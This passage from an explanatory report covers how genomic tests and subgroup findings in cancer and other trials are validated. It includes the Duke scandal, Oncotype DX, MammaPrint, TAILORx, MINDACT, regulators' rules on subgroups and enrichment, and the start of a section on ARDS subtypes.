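The NCI contacted Duke in September 2009, and Duke suspended the trials in October. Its ethics board asked two outside statisticians whether the methods were valid. During their review, Baggerly examined newly posted Duke data, found that every sample used to validate the cisplatin and pemetrexed tests had the wrong label, and sent a report to Duke officials. The officials did not give the report to the reviewers because they feared it would bias them. The reviewers concluded that the approach was "viable and likely to succeed", although they could find no description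 of the methods detailed enough to replicate the results. Duke restarted the trials in February 2010.

The NCI then discovered that it was partly funding the cisplatin trial. It asked for the data and code, could not reproduce the results, and in June 2010 asked Duke for the original measurements. In July more than 30 statisticians and bioinformatics scientists wrote to the NCI's director about the trials, which Duke suspended again.

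William Barry, a Duke statistician, found the original drug-sensitivity data for the ovarian cell lines that the group had used to confirm the cisplatin test. These data differed from what Duke had given the NCI. The test's predictions were significantly associated with the incorrect measurements and had no association with the correct ones. Duke told the NCI in October 2010 that several validation datasets were corrupted and ended all three trials over the next few months. The Duke group retracted the 2006 paper in January 2011.

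The ovarian cell lines were separate from the discovery data, as confirmation data should be, but this did not make the confirmation reliable because the outcomes were wrong. Nobody outside the group had a correct copy to check them against.

### What the Institute of Medicine recommended

The Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, set out a sequence of steps for tests based on large sets of molecular measurements:

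1. The developers define the test completely, including the measurements, every step of the computation and the intended use, and lock the computation.
2. They confirm the locked test on samples that played no part in building it. Where feasible, they don't see the patients' outcomes until they have applied the test.
3. They put the data in an independently managed database and make the code available, so that outsiders can repeat the analysis.
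4. They discuss the test and its intended use with the FDA, then validate it in a laboratory that holds the federal certification required for reporting results on patients.
5. Only then do they run a trial to find out whether using the test helps patients. They don't change the test during the trial without amending the protocol and talking to the FDA, and a substantial change may mean starting the trial again.

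In exceptional circumstances, the Institute of Medicine allowed developers to take a test to the clinical laboratory without first checking it on an independent sample, but warned that the test would then be more likely to fail there. The Institute believed that the steps it recommended would have prevented the problems at Duke. That seems right for the unlocked models and the missing lung-cancer samples. The corrupted outcomes would have been harder to catch, because someone would have had to compare the shared data with the original laboratory records, as Barry eventually did.

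An investigational device exemption (IDE) is the FDA's permission to use an unapproved device in a study to collect evidence about its safety and effectiveness. Duke's ethics board thought the Duke trials did not need one, because it believed that the FDA did not count computational models as devices and that choosing among standard drugs posed no significant risk to patients. In 2009 the FDA wrote to the investigators that the tests did have to go through the IDE process. The investigators amended the protocols and asked whether the tests still had to. When the FDA did not reply, the board decided that no exemption was necessary. Its chair later accepted that this had been wrong.

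Although each drug was an accepted treatment, a patient whose tumour would have responded to one can lose that chance if a faulty test assigns the other. The board's reasoning about risk overlooked this. McShane, Cavenagh and colleagues (2013), in *Criteria for the use of omics-based predictors in clinical trials*, explain that the IDE rules apply to devices posing significant risk, including risk from the treatment a test result leads to. The Institute of Medicine described consulting the FDA as a legal requirement whenever a trial lets test results influence care. It also recommended consultation in other trials, because it is not always clear whether they need an IDE.

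*Criteria for the use of omics-based predictors* turned the general steps into the NCI's checklist of 30 points. Several closely match what went wrong at Duke. Investigators should check whether laboratory batches could explain an association with outcome. They should use exactly the computation, including any cut-offs, for which they claim good performance, and it should work on one patient at a time. A statistician should control the links between test results and outcomes. Investigators should also search journals for criticism and retractions, which would have turned up the 2007 letter. Other points are more practical, such as whether an ordinary hospital can supply enough tissue and whether the result will arrive in time to be useful.

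The checklist also requires investigators to show which parts of the test are sound enough to influence treatment. The NCI had already insisted on this for another Duke test, which predicted outcomes in lung cancer. It worried that laboratory batches might affect the results, so it allowed a trial to evaluate the test but not to choose treatment with it. When the NCI later obtained the code, it found the model was unstable. The trial had kept the test's results hidden, so they could not have misdirected anyone's care.

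### How the two breast-cancer tests were built

Oncotype DX and MammaPrint have a narrower purpose than the Duke signatures. Many breast cancers need oestrogen to grow, and women with these cancers take endocrine therapy after surgery to block or lower it. Most would stay free of cancer on this treatment alone, but some would not. A test that identified women at very low risk of recurrence could spare them chemotherapy without predicting which drug suited them.

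Oncotype DX gives a recurrence score from 0 to 100. Its developers chose 250 candidate genes from earlier research and compared their activity with recurrence in 447 patients from three studies. They settled on 21 genes, of which, according to *The Prognostic and Predictive Value of Genomic Assays*, 16 are related to cancer, through processes such as cell growth, invasion and oestrogen signalling, and five are reference genes. The developers fixed the formula and its cut-offs, 18 and 31, before they applied the test to stored tumours from 668 women who had taken tamoxifen, an endocrine drug, in an older trial, NSABP B-14. The results confirmed that the fixed rule could identify a prognostic subgroup, as the cancer had spread to distant organs within ten years in 7% of women in the low-score group, 14% in the middle group and 31% in the high-score group.

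The developers then looked for a predictive effect in NSABP B-20, which had randomly assigned women to tamoxifen alone or with chemotherapy. Chemotherapy reduced distant recurrence at ten years by 27.6 percentage points among women scoring 31 or more, but changed it by only about one point among those scoring below 18. However, the developers had chosen the genes partly because they separated good from bad outcomes in B-20's tamoxifen-only patients. High scorers in that arm therefore probably did worse than new patients with the same scores would have, which inflates the apparent benefit of chemotherapy for high scorers. This bias is unlikely to account for all of the 27.6-point difference, but it means B-20 did not independently confirm the predictive effect.

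Researchers in the Netherlands built MammaPrint from data on about 25,000 genes in tumours from 78 young women whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes. They ranked genes by how strongly their activity correlated with the cancer spreading within five years, added them to the model in small batches and stopped at 70, where prediction was best. In their next study, of 295 women, those with a poor signature were about five times as likely as the others to develop distant metastases, but 61 of the 295 had also been among the original 78. In a later European study of 302 other women, the ratio was about 2.3. The patients also differed in other ways, so the overlap may not explain the whole drop, but 2.3 is the better estimate for patients whose data were not used to build the signature.

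### When stored samples can confirm a subgroup

A trial like TAILORx takes more than a decade. Researchers can get an answer in months by testing stored tumours from a finished trial, because the patients have already been followed up. They often call this a prospective-retrospective design, because the patients joined a trial with a fixed protocol and only the test comes later. *Use of Archived Specimens in Evaluation of Prognostic and Predictive Biomarkers* (Simon, Paik and Hayes, 2009) called fully prospective randomised trials the gold standard but proposed a scale of evidence that also gives weight to archived samples. Soonmyung Paik had led the B-14 and B-20 studies.

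ASCO, the American Society of Clinical Oncology, lists four conditions adapted from that paper. First, enough patients from a prospective trial must have usable tissue to give the analysis adequate power, and those patients must be representative of the whole trial. For a predictive marker, the trial should generally be randomised. Second, the test must work reliably on stored tissue, which may have degraded. Third, researchers must write down the complete test and analysis plan before they run the test on the samples. Fourth, they must repeat the result with samples from at least one similar but separate trial.

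The last condition exists because a completed trial leaves more room for selective reporting than a new one. A company with ten candidate tests can try them all on the same stored tumours and publish the one that works. On the scale reproduced in slides from the National Academies, a study of archived trial samples needs another study to support it, while a prospective trial designed to test the marker doesn't strictly need one. Researchers have validated *KRAS*, a gene whose mutations predict that two colorectal-cancer drugs will not work, using archived trial samples, according to *Biomarker-Guided Repurposing of Chemotherapeutic Drugs for Cancer Therapy*. The makers of ArteraAI Prostate, an AI test discussed later in this report, also relied on archived trials.

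B-14 meets most of the conditions. B-20 is weaker because it overlaps with the discovery data and fewer than a third of its patients had usable tumour samples. The Duke group's European study also used samples from a randomised trial, but the quality of that trial could not make up for the lack of a single locked rule or for laboratory batches that coincided with the treatment arms.

### TAILORx

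TAILORx tested the range of recurrence scores where doctors were least sure what to do. It enrolled 10,273 women with oestrogen-sensitive, HER2-negative cancer that had not reached the lymph nodes. (HER2 is a growth-promoting protein with its own targeted drugs.) The investigators lowered the score-group boundaries to 11 and 26 to reduce the risk of undertreatment. *The clinician’s perspective on the 21-gene assay in early breast cancer* gives the size of each group.

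| Recurrence score | Women | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 1,619 | Endocrine therapy alone |
| 11–25 | 6,711 | Random assignment to endocrine therapy alone or with chemotherapy |
| 26–100 | 1,389 | Endocrine therapy with chemotherapy |

McShane and colleagues explain why the investigators randomised only the middle group. The investigators thought women with recurrence scores below 11 had too low a risk of recurrence for chemotherapy to help much, and the results supported this. After five years, 99.3% of these women were free of distant recurrence, so chemotherapy could have helped fewer than one in a hundred of them over that period.

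In the middle group, the trial asked whether leaving out chemotherapy was non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a margin set in advance. The main outcome was invasive disease-free survival, which counts recurrences, new invasive cancers and deaths. The investigators were prepared to tolerate a fall from 90% to 87% at five years. As a hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which these events occur, that is

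$$\frac{\ln 0.87}{\ln 0.90} = 1.32.$$

The hazard ratio, published in 2018, was 1.08, and its whole 95% interval, from 0.94 to 1.24, was below the margin. After nine years, 83.3% of women on endocrine therapy alone and 84.3% of those who also had chemotherapy were alive without invasive disease. In the same order, 94.5% and 95.0% were free of distant recurrence, and *Impact of the 21-Gene Assay in Patients with High-Clinical Risk* gives overall survival as 93.9% and 93.8%. An update at 12 years still found almost no difference, with about 93% of women in each arm free of distant recurrence.

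About 18% of the women assigned to chemotherapy didn't have it, and about 5% of those assigned to endocrine therapy alone did. This switching makes the arms look more alike, which favours a finding of non-inferiority. Chemotherapy use differed between the arms by about 76 percentage points instead of 100. If the women who switched were otherwise like the rest, the 1-point difference in disease-free survival would have been about 1.3 points with full adherence, which would hardly change anyone's decision.

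Women in TAILORx who scored 26 or more all received chemotherapy, so the trial could not show that they gained from it, or that they gained more than women with lower scores. *Impact of the 21-Gene Assay* therefore goes further than the design supports when it describes TAILORx as having confirmed the score's predictive value as well as its prognostic value. The evidence for predictive value still comes mainly from archived samples, such as those from B-20. This hardly matters for a woman with a score between 11 and 25 who is deciding whether to skip chemotherapy, because TAILORx tested that choice directly.

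### MINDACT

MINDACT compared MammaPrint with the usual way of judging risk. Its investigators in nine European countries classified each of 6,693 women twice. A computer program determined clinical risk from features such as tumour size, grade and lymph nodes, and MammaPrint determined genomic risk. Women at low risk on both skipped chemotherapy, and women at high risk on both were advised to have it. The investigators randomised only the women whose results conflicted, assigning them to treatment based on either their clinical or their genomic risk.

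MINDACT used its patients efficiently, because the assignment affected treatment for every woman the investigators randomised. McShane and colleagues point out that a trial which randomises everyone between using a marker and ignoring it is wasteful, because many patients get the same treatment either way.

The critical group was the 1,550 women at high clinical but low genomic risk, who would ordinarily have had chemotherapy. The investigators decided beforehand that the test would succeed if, among those who skipped chemotherapy, the 95% confidence interval for the share free of distant metastasis at five years had a lower end of at least 92%. The estimate was 94.7% (95% confidence interval 92.5% to 96.2%), so the test passed by half a percentage point. Sparano (2018), in *Prognostic gene expression assays in breast cancer*, cites this result as evidence of the test's clinical usefulness.

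The 92% threshold applied only to the women who skipped chemotherapy, so meeting it could show that they did well, but not that chemotherapy would have made no difference to them. When the investigators compared the arms, women assigned to chemotherapy did 1.5 percentage points better at five years, but the trial was too small to establish whether the difference was due to chance. By eight years the gap was 2.6 points (92.0% against 89.4%), and the confidence interval for the hazard ratio, 0.48 to 0.92, excluded 1, the value for no effect. MammaPrint had identified women whose risk was low enough to meet a standard set in advance. Doctors and patients can reasonably disagree about whether 2.6 points justifies chemotherapy, given its risks to the heart and nerves.

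The 592 women with the opposite conflict, low clinical and high genomic risk, did about equally well at five years with and without chemotherapy. The group was small, but its results do not support giving chemotherapy based on high genomic risk alone.

### Younger women: a new subgroup to confirm

Beyond the trial's main question, the TAILORx investigators tested whether the effect of chemotherapy varied with other characteristics, and found that it varied with the combination of age and recurrence score (P = 0.004). Women over 50 did not benefit from chemotherapy. Among women of 50 or younger, it reduced distant recurrence at nine years by about 1.6 percentage points for scores 16 to 20 and about 6.5 points for scores 21 to 25.

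This analysis was exploratory. The P value is not adjusted for the other combinations the investigators could have reported, and the trial was not designed to test these bands within the 11–25 range. Although the investigators had carefully collected the TAILORx data to confirm something else, they were discovery data for the new subgroup.

Other trials have since found much the same pattern. *Favorable locoregional control in clinically node-negative hormone-receptor positive breast cancer* reports that in RxPONDER, a randomised trial in women whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes and who scored 25 or lower, chemotherapy improved outcomes before the menopause but not after it. In MINDACT's high-clinical, low-genomic group, chemotherapy was associated at eight years with 5.0 percentage points less distant metastasis among women aged 50 or younger and 0.2 points less among older women.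 The standard errors were 2.8 and 2.1 points, so the difference between the two age groups is 4.8 points, with a standard error of 3.5 and a P value of about 0.17. MINDACT alone would not have established that age matters, but RxPONDER's result is much stronger evidence, and together the trials make chance an unlikely explanation.

The trials did not establish why younger women benefit from chemotherapy. Chemotherapy kills cancer cells, but it also damages the ovaries and often brings on early menopause. The resulting drop in oestrogen itself helps treat these cancers. Women past menopause have no ovarian function left to lose. Most of the younger women in TAILORx took endocrine therapy without drugs to suppress their ovaries, so chemotherapy may have helped them largely by suppressing ovarian function. If so, those drugs could have given them most of the benefit without the toxicity of chemotherapy,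 though the drugs have side effects of their own.

The larger benefit at higher scores might mean that chemotherapy was killing fast-growing tumours, or it might only reflect those women's higher risk, since the same proportional effect gives a larger benefit to women at higher risk. Random assignment shows that chemotherapy caused the benefit, but not how. *What Is Known about Breast Cancer in Young Women?* describes the value of chemotherapy as unclear for young women at low risk who receive the best available endocrine therapy.

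OFSET, a trial run by the American research group NRG Oncology, addresses that uncertainty. It is for premenopausal women with recurrence scores of 25 or lower whose nodes, score or clinical features suggest that chemotherapy might help. All receive ovarian suppression and endocrine therapy, and the investigators randomly assign half to have chemotherapy as well. They opened the trial in 2023 and planned to enrol almost 4,000 women. In 2026 it is far too early for an answer because recurrences of these cancers accumulate over many years.

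OFSET selects women by menopausal status, while the TAILORx finding used an age limit of 50. Menopausal status is closer to the proposed cause, but OFSET will not test exactly the same subgroup. It also includes no postmenopausal women, so it can't confirm that the effect of chemotherapy differs between younger and older women. If chemotherapy adds no benefit in OFSET, premenopausal women like those in the trial can take ovarian suppression instead. If it does add benefit, the early menopause it causes cannot explain all of that benefit.

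## Rules for subgroups in drug trials

US and European drug laws set standards of evidence for effectiveness but do not specify a statistical test for subgroups. Regulators explain in guidance how they apply the standards to subgroups. US law requires "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled investigations. The FDA historically took this to mean two trials, according to Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026), but since 1997 the law has expressly allowed it to rely on one trial with confirmatory evidence. European regulators must refuse a drug if its balance of benefits and risks is unfavourable, or if the company has not given enough evidence that it works.

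The FDA's guidance *Enrichment Strategies for Clinical Trials to Support Determination of Effectiveness* (2019) does not bind the agency or companies, and its use of "should" indicates only a recommendation. A company can use another approach if it meets the legal standard, but it then has to persuade reviewers who would have preferred the recommended one.

### Naming subgroups in advance

*Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials*, known as ICH E9, is a 1998 guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common guidelines. E9 tells companies to set out the main analysis before the trial begins. A company that wants to claim a benefit in a subgroup should include that subgroup in the planned analysis and allow for the extra test. E9 treats most other subgroup analyses as exploratory, and warns that regulators are unlikely to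 accept a conclusion about efficacy or safety based on exploratory analyses alone.

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the investigation of subgroups in confirmatory clinical trials* (2019) is written mainly for assessors who have to interpret exploratory results. Under the guideline, companies should sort patient characteristics before the trial by how likely they are to change the drug's effect. If there is strong reason to expect very different responses, the company should usually run separate trials. If there is some reason to expect a difference, such as the drug's mechanism or the severity of the disease, the characteristic defines a "key" subgroup that assessors will examine closely. The remaining characteristics are exploratory.

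Listing a characteristic in the protocol does not alone count as advance interest in it, because a company could list 50 and later present whichever one worked as a prediction.

The agency is wary of the kind of subgroup an algorithm tends to produce. It expects subgroups based on one characteristic to be enough in most cases, and urges particular care with biomarkers, partly because researchers usually know little about what each one predicts. The agency accepts risk scores that combine many measurements if doctors already use them widely. This would include APACHE II but not a score an algorithm had just learned from the trial.

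### When one subgroup does badly in a successful trial

Suppose a trial shows convincingly that a drug works, but patients with kidney disease seem to gain nothing. Interaction tests often miss real differences of this kind because they have little power. The European Medicines Agency therefore advises assessors who use these tests to set the significance level above 5% and not to correct for the number of subgroups examined.

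This produces many false alarms. If an assessor tests ten unrelated characteristics at the 10% level, and the drug works equally well in everyone, there is a 65% chance that at least one test will be significant. But each false alarm has only a 5% chance of recurring in the same direction in a second trial of the same kind. Assessors are supposed to use such checks to discard them.

A poor result in a subgroup may count as credible if there is either a biological reason to expect it or evidence of it in more than one source of data. The company can't dismiss the result because nobody named the subgroup in advance, since allowing this would reward companies for not naming subgroups where the drug might fail. The agency thinks statistical methods that pull extreme estimates towards the average can help to temper a surprisingly good result, but it does not accept them as grounds for ignoring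 a bad one.

A credible subgroup finding leads to further examination, which may end in a warning on the label or the exclusion of the subgroup from the approval. Because the threshold is low, chance findings can pass it. If a drug's true benefit is the same in every patient and equals three standard errors in the whole trial, a subgroup with a tenth of the patients still has about a 17% chance of appearing to do worse on the drug than on the control. The agency acknowledges that a biological explanation is often easy to find once the result is known, so plausibility alone is a weak safeguard against wrongly excluding a small group of patients.

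### When a company wants approval for one subgroup

Sometimes a drug's overall benefit is statistically significant but too small to justify its risks, so the company or regulator looks for patients who benefit more. The European Medicines Agency then requires much stronger evidence, and even stronger evidence if the trial failed overall.

| Result in the whole trial | Proposed use of the subgroup | Evidence normally expected |
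|---|---|---|
| Convincing benefit | Treat a poor result in the subgroup as credible | A biological reason for it, or the same result in other data |
| Significant, but benefit or safety unconvincing | Approve the drug only for the subgroup | A clinically recognised subgroup, usually considered in advance; a pharmacological reason; a strong effect, usually larger than in the whole trial; replication; and acceptable risks within the subgroup |
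| Not significant | Approve the drug for the subgroup anyway | A new trial. In rare cases, everything in the row above, plus a clear explanation of why the trial failed and why another is unfeasible or unnecessary |

If a company has only one main trial, it cannot look for replication in a second. The agency then expects the biological case and the subgroup data to be exceptionally strong, a standard that would have been hard for Xigris to meet.

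The asymmetry makes sense because the two decisions start from different evidence. When a trial succeeds and regulators exclude one subgroup, the approval for everyone else still rests on an overall benefit that the trial was designed to test. A failed trial has not established any such benefit. If the maker of a useless drug tests ten separate subgroups at the one-sided 2.5% level, it has about a 22% chance of finding at least one that favours the drug. If it must then repeat the result in a new trial at the same level, the chance of a false approval falls to about 0.6%.

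The developers of BiDil, which combines the heart failure drugs isosorbide dinitrate and hydralazine, took this second route. According to the FDA, two earlier trials in racially mixed populations had shown no overall benefit. Later analyses suggested that the combination helped Black patients and did little for White patients. The developers then ran a placebo-controlled trial in 1,050 patients who identified as Black, and the FDA approved the combination for that group.

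That trial confirmed that the drug worked in the selected patients. Because it included no White patients, it could not confirm that the effect differed by race. The evidence for that difference still came from the two earlier trials. The FDA estimated that it would have taken 16,000 patients to establish the small effect suggested in White patients, which was perhaps a third as large. Race may also have been a proxy for some unmeasured biological or social difference.

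The US FDA has sometimes approved a cancer drug for a trial's whole population even when the benefit appeared mainly in one subgroup, according to a review cited in *WATCH* (Sechidis, Sun and colleagues, 2024).

### Choosing patients before the trial

A company that already suspects which patients will benefit from a drug can select them for the trial. This is a form of enrichment, which means using a patient characteristic to choose a population in which a trial is more likely to detect a drug's effect, if it has one.

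In prognostic enrichment, investigators choose patients at high risk of the outcome. The FDA gives the example of a drug that halves mortality, from 10% to 5% in high-risk patients and from 1% to 0.5% in low-risk patients. With 90% power and a two-sided 5% test, a trial would need about 1,160 high-risk patients or about 12,500 low-risk patients to detect the effect.

The FDA has generally approved drugs based on such trials without requiring studies in a broader population, and it has usually approved them for patients like those in the trial. When companies later tested the drugs in people at lower risk, they generally found a benefit, though often a smaller one. However, the trial of Xigris in low-risk patients found no benefit.

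In predictive enrichment, investigators choose patients who are more likely to respond to the drug. The saving can be larger because patients who don't respond dilute the average effect. If a fraction *p* of patients have the marker, and the effect in the others is a fraction *r* of the effect in those with it, a trial of unselected patients must be larger than a trial of marker-positive patients by a factor of about

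$$\frac{1}{\left(p + (1-p)\,r\right)^2}.$$

If a quarter of patients have the marker and the drug does nothing for the rest, an unselected trial needs 16 times as many patients as a trial that enrols only patients with the marker. If the rest get half the effect, it needs about 2.6 times as many. These ratios match the FDA's figures. They assume a perfectly accurate marker and count only patients who join the trial. Investigators must test four people to enrol one with the marker, so in the first case they test a quarter as many people as the unselected trial would enrol.

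Selecting the patients most likely to benefit can make a drug easier to approve. Trastuzumab, a breast-cancer drug, blocks HER2, a protein that about 25% of breast cancers make in excess. It lengthened survival by about five months in patients who had these tumours and whose cancer had spread. The gain would have been less than two months in a trial that didn't select patients by HER2. The FDA thinks approval might then have been hard to justify, because the drug can damage the heart.

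Selecting patients by how a short-term measurement responds to a drug is less reliable. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, investigators gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress extra heartbeats, and randomised only those whose extra beats fell by at least 70%. Patients with many extra beats were known to die suddenly more often, so suppressing the beats seemed likely to save lives. Instead, the drugs more than doubled mortality. The investigators had correctly identified the patients whose extra beats responded, but that response did not predict survival.

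The FDA encourages companies to include some marker-negative patients unless, as with vemurafenib, earlier studies or a strong biological argument show that they won't respond. Without these patients, the trial can't show whether the marker's cut-off is in the right place. How many to include depends on the drug's toxicity, the size of the marker-negative group and how much doctors will want to prescribe the drug off-label. If only 10% of patients have the marker and the drug has serious side effects, widespread use in the other 90% could make the drug do more harm than good overall. Even a trial with some marker-negative patients is usually too small to rule out a benefit in them, and the FDA would not generally delay an important drug for lack of those data.

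### Finding and testing a subgroup in one trial

Enrichment requires a marker, and sometimes the company has thousands of candidate genes but no reason to choose any of them. Boris Freidlin and Richard Simon proposed the adaptive signature design for this situation in 2005. The company searches for a subgroup among the first patients in the trial and tests it in the rest.

Suppose investigators randomly assign 400 patients in equal numbers to a new cancer drug or standard treatment. On standard treatment, tumours shrink in 25% of patients. A quarter of patients have tumours with a pattern of gene activity that makes them sensitive to the new drug, and 65% of these patients respond to it. In everyone else it works no better than standard treatment. Nobody knows the pattern when the trial begins. The analysis has three steps:

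1. Statisticians compare the two treatments in all 400 patients, using a two-sided test at the 4% level. If the difference is significant, the company claims a benefit in the whole population.
2. If it isn't, they use the first 200 patients to build a classifier, looking for genes whose activity goes with a larger difference between the treatments. They then lock it.
3. They apply the classifier to the other 200 patients, using only measurements from before treatment. Among those it labels sensitive, they compare the two treatments at the 1% level.

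If the drug works in nobody, the chance of a false claim is at most 4% + 1% = 5%. This limit holds even though some patients contribute to both tests, because the chance that at least one of two things happens never exceeds the sum of their separate chances. The first 200 patients count only in the overall test, since their data are used to find the subgroup.

In this example, the overall response rate on the new drug is 35%, and the overall test has about 56% power. Running that test at the full 5% level would have given 59%, so reserving 1% for the subgroup lowers its power by only about 3 percentage points. A perfect classifier would label about 50 of the last 200 patients sensitive. With 25 of them on each treatment, the subgroup test has about 70% power to detect the 40-point difference. The chance that at least one of the two tests succeeds is about 82%.

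A real classifier would do worse because statisticians would have to build it from data on thousands of genes in 200 patients. If only half of the patients it labels sensitive really are, the difference in the subgroup shrinks to 20 points and the subgroup test's power falls to about 14%. The design still controls false claims, but it may rarely identify the sensitive patients.

The design helps the company avoid abandoning a drug that works in a minority, but it does not protect the majority from unnecessary treatment. In the example, three-quarters of patients gain nothing, yet the overall test has a 56% chance of succeeding, which would allow the company to claim a benefit for everyone. A significant result in the labelled patients also does not show that the others don't benefit.

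The FDA outlines this approach in its enrichment guidance. It wants the trial's blinding scrupulously protected, perhaps by having an independent group analyse the markers, and advises companies to discuss any such plan with the agency in advance. Under the European guideline, the last 200 patients would still be part of a single trial, so an assessor could reasonably ask for replication elsewhere.

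### Changing who joins the trial

Investigators using the adaptive signature design enrol the same kinds of patients throughout the trial, whereas in adaptive enrichment they look at the results partway through and change who can join. For example, they might stop enrolling marker-negative patients if the drug seems to do little for them, or move a biomarker's cut-off. The FDA expects them to plan the change beforehand and to control the extra false positives that can come from looking at the results early and examining several subgroups. Changing the entry criteria does not itself require a further correction, provided that the final analysis includes every randomised patient from the originally planned sample.

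In *An explainable machine learning-based phenomapping strategy for adaptive predictive enrichment*, Oikonomou, Thangaraj and colleagues (2023) used data from two finished trials to simulate a version in which an algorithm decides whom to favour. IRIS compared the diabetes drug pioglitazone with placebo in 3,876 people who had recently had a stroke or a brief warning stroke and who responded poorly to insulin. SPRINT compared a systolic blood-pressure target below 120 with one below 140 in 9,361 people at raised cardiovascular risk. Both treatments worked. In IRIS, a stroke or heart attack occurred in 9.0% of patients on the drug and 11.8% on placebo. In SPRINT, a heart attack, stroke, heart failure or cardiovascular death occurred in 5.2% of patients with the lower target and 6.8% with the higher one.

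The researchers replayed each trial and paused after 50, 100 and 150 of these events. At each pause, they randomly split the patients enrolled so far into two halves. In one half, the algorithm compared the treatments among patients with similar characteristics and learned to predict how much each person would benefit. In the other half, the researchers divided patients by predicted benefit and ran an interaction test. If the test's P value was below 0.2 and a revised calculation showed that the trial could keep its power without a larger sample, they enrolled only 50% to 95% of the remaining candidates, favouring those with higher predicted benefit, and still assigned treatments at random.

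| | IRIS | SPRINT |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the original trial | 3,876 | 9,361 |
| Average in ten simulations | 3,304 | 7,711 |
| Reduction | 14.8% | 17.6% |
| Original hazard ratio | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Average hazard ratio in the simulations | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The treatment effect remained significant in every simulation. When the researchers shuffled the patients' characteristics to remove any link with benefit, the trials did not shrink significantly.

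The savings are less certain than the consistency of these results suggests. All ten simulations of each trial reused the same patients and outcomes, so the variation between them reflects randomness in the algorithm and gives little indication of how the method would perform in a new trial. Oikonomou and colleagues planned the IRIS simulation using the trial's observed event rates, which a real sponsor would not have in advance. They also stretched SPRINT's enrolment from 2.4 years to five, giving the algorithm more time to learn before recruitment ended. A sponsor would also still have to screen every candidate the algorithm turned away.

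The evidence that the algorithm found the right patients is also weak. The researchers repeated the learning step on different random halves of the data. Their ratios of agreement to disagreement imply that two runs agreed on which of two patients would benefit more 62% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The hazard ratios barely improved after selection. The shuffled data kept the treatment's average benefit, so the test on them could show whether the algorithm would find false differences between patients, but not how often the whole procedure would approve a useless drug.

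Even if the method worked as intended, it would not produce one confirmed subgroup. The algorithm trained a new model at each pause, so patients joined under different rules at different times. A regulator could approve the treatment on the overall result, but before it could limit approval to patients with high predicted benefit, the company would have to lock one model and test it on new patients.

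### Exploring a finished trial

Companies also search trials for subgroups without intending to prove anything to a regulator, for instance to decide whom to enrol in the next trial. Sechidis and colleagues, most of them statisticians at the drug company Novartis, proposed a procedure for companies to use in such searches, the Workflow for Assessing Treatment Effect Heterogeneity (WATCH). They describe it as exploratory, not confirmatory.

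The team first chooses the outcome and the patient characteristics, often no more than 10 to 15, ideally before anyone sees the trial's results. It rates the earlier evidence that each characteristic changes the drug's effect as none, low, moderate or high, and expects "low" to be the most common rating. It then checks and prepares the data. Next, it runs a single test of whether the effect varies with any of the characteristics, then looks at which ones matter and plots the differences. Finally, specialists from several fields weigh the findings against outside evidence.

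The single test covers all the characteristics at once. If it shows little sign that the effect varies, the team should treat any striking subgroup that turns up later as probably due to chance. WATCH is meant to give an overview of how the effect varies, so it does not have to identify a subgroup.

Sechidis and colleagues avoid confirmatory claims because analysts exploring a trial keep changing the analysis in response to what they see, which makes the usual error rates misleading. Newer statistical methods can correct for some kinds of selection, but only if the analyst follows a selection procedure fixed beforehand. A company with several trials can leave one out of the search and use it to check the findings.

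### Draft guidance in 2025 and 2026

ICH has been preparing E20, a guideline on adaptive trials that would apply across its member regions. ICH endorsed the draft, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), in June 2025. The FDA's notice of the draft, *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), was still marked "Not for implementation" in May 2026, and in August the European Medicines Agency was still asking for comments in *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials*. As a draft, E20 imposes no requirements.

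The ICH E20 draft guideline (2025) covers changes to a trial that the company specifies in advance and makes after an interim analysis. According to pharmaphorum's *On the ICH E20 draft guideline (2025) for adaptive clinical trials*, its principles include controlling false positives, estimating treatment effects appropriately and protecting the integrity of the trial, and it gives more recognition to enrichment designs. A company that wanted an algorithm to choose patients partway through a trial would therefore have to specify beforehand how the algorithm learns and what its output can change. The draft does not cover subgroups that an algorithm finds after the trial has ended.

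The FDA published separate draft guidance in January 2025 on using AI to support decisions about drugs. It proposes that a company state the question the model will help answer and how much the decision will depend on the model, then test the model more rigorously the more harm a wrong answer could do. One example is a model that identifies trial participants at low risk of a life-threatening reaction, so that they can go home after a dose instead of spending 24 hours under observation. These participants form a prognostic subgroup, and the FDA treats the model as high-risk because a patient wrongly sent home could die. The draft gives a general procedure for showing that a model is credible for a particular use, but it does not set a special standard of proof for subgroups in which a drug is supposed to work better.

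A change to the FDA's general standard could matter more. In June 2026 the agency issued revised draft guidance on substantial evidence. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance On Demonstrating Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness* (2026) interprets the draft as moving the default from two main trials to one trial with confirmatory evidence, while Mondaq's other article finds no explicit endorsement of a single-trial default. Confirmatory evidence could include early clinical studies, laboratory work on the drug's mechanism, or data on related drugs. It may help show that a drug works, but much of it can't show whether the effect differs between two groups of patients. If more companies run only one large trial, fewer will have a second trial to check a subgroup in.

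## Two inflammatory types of acute lung failure: from cluster analysis to a trial

In acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), fluid leaks into the air sacs of the lungs and the blood no longer gets enough oxygen. Pneumonia and sepsis are common causes. Doctors diagnose ARDS when blood oxygen falls quickly, a chest X-ray shows cloudy patches in both lungs, and heart failure does not fully explain these findings. In *Acute respiratory distress syndrome subphenotypes and differential response to simvastatin*, Calfee, Delucchi and colleagues (2018) put mortality at 30% to 40% and note that dozens of drugs failed in clinical trials after looking promising in earlier research.

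One possible reason is that the diagnosis covers several diseases that need different drugs. In 2014 Carolyn Calfee's group used a statistical model to divide patients into two types, one with much more inflammation than the other. Over the next eleven years, researchers found the types again in other patients, reported that a common cholesterol drug helped patients of one type, and tried out a bedside test. A trial that tests drugs separately in each type enrolled its first patient in November 2025.

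### How latent class analysis finds groups

Latent class analysis treats a population as a mixture of unlabelled groups. Statisticians developed the underlying approach more than a century ago to work out whether a crab population contained two subspecies. The analyst chooses the number of classes and supplies measurements on each patient. The software starts with a rough guess at the classes and calculates each patient's probability of belonging to each one. It uses those probabilities as weights to re-estimate the size of each class and how the measurements are distributed within it, then repeats both steps until the fit stops improving.

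For a patient with measurements x, the probability of belonging to class k is

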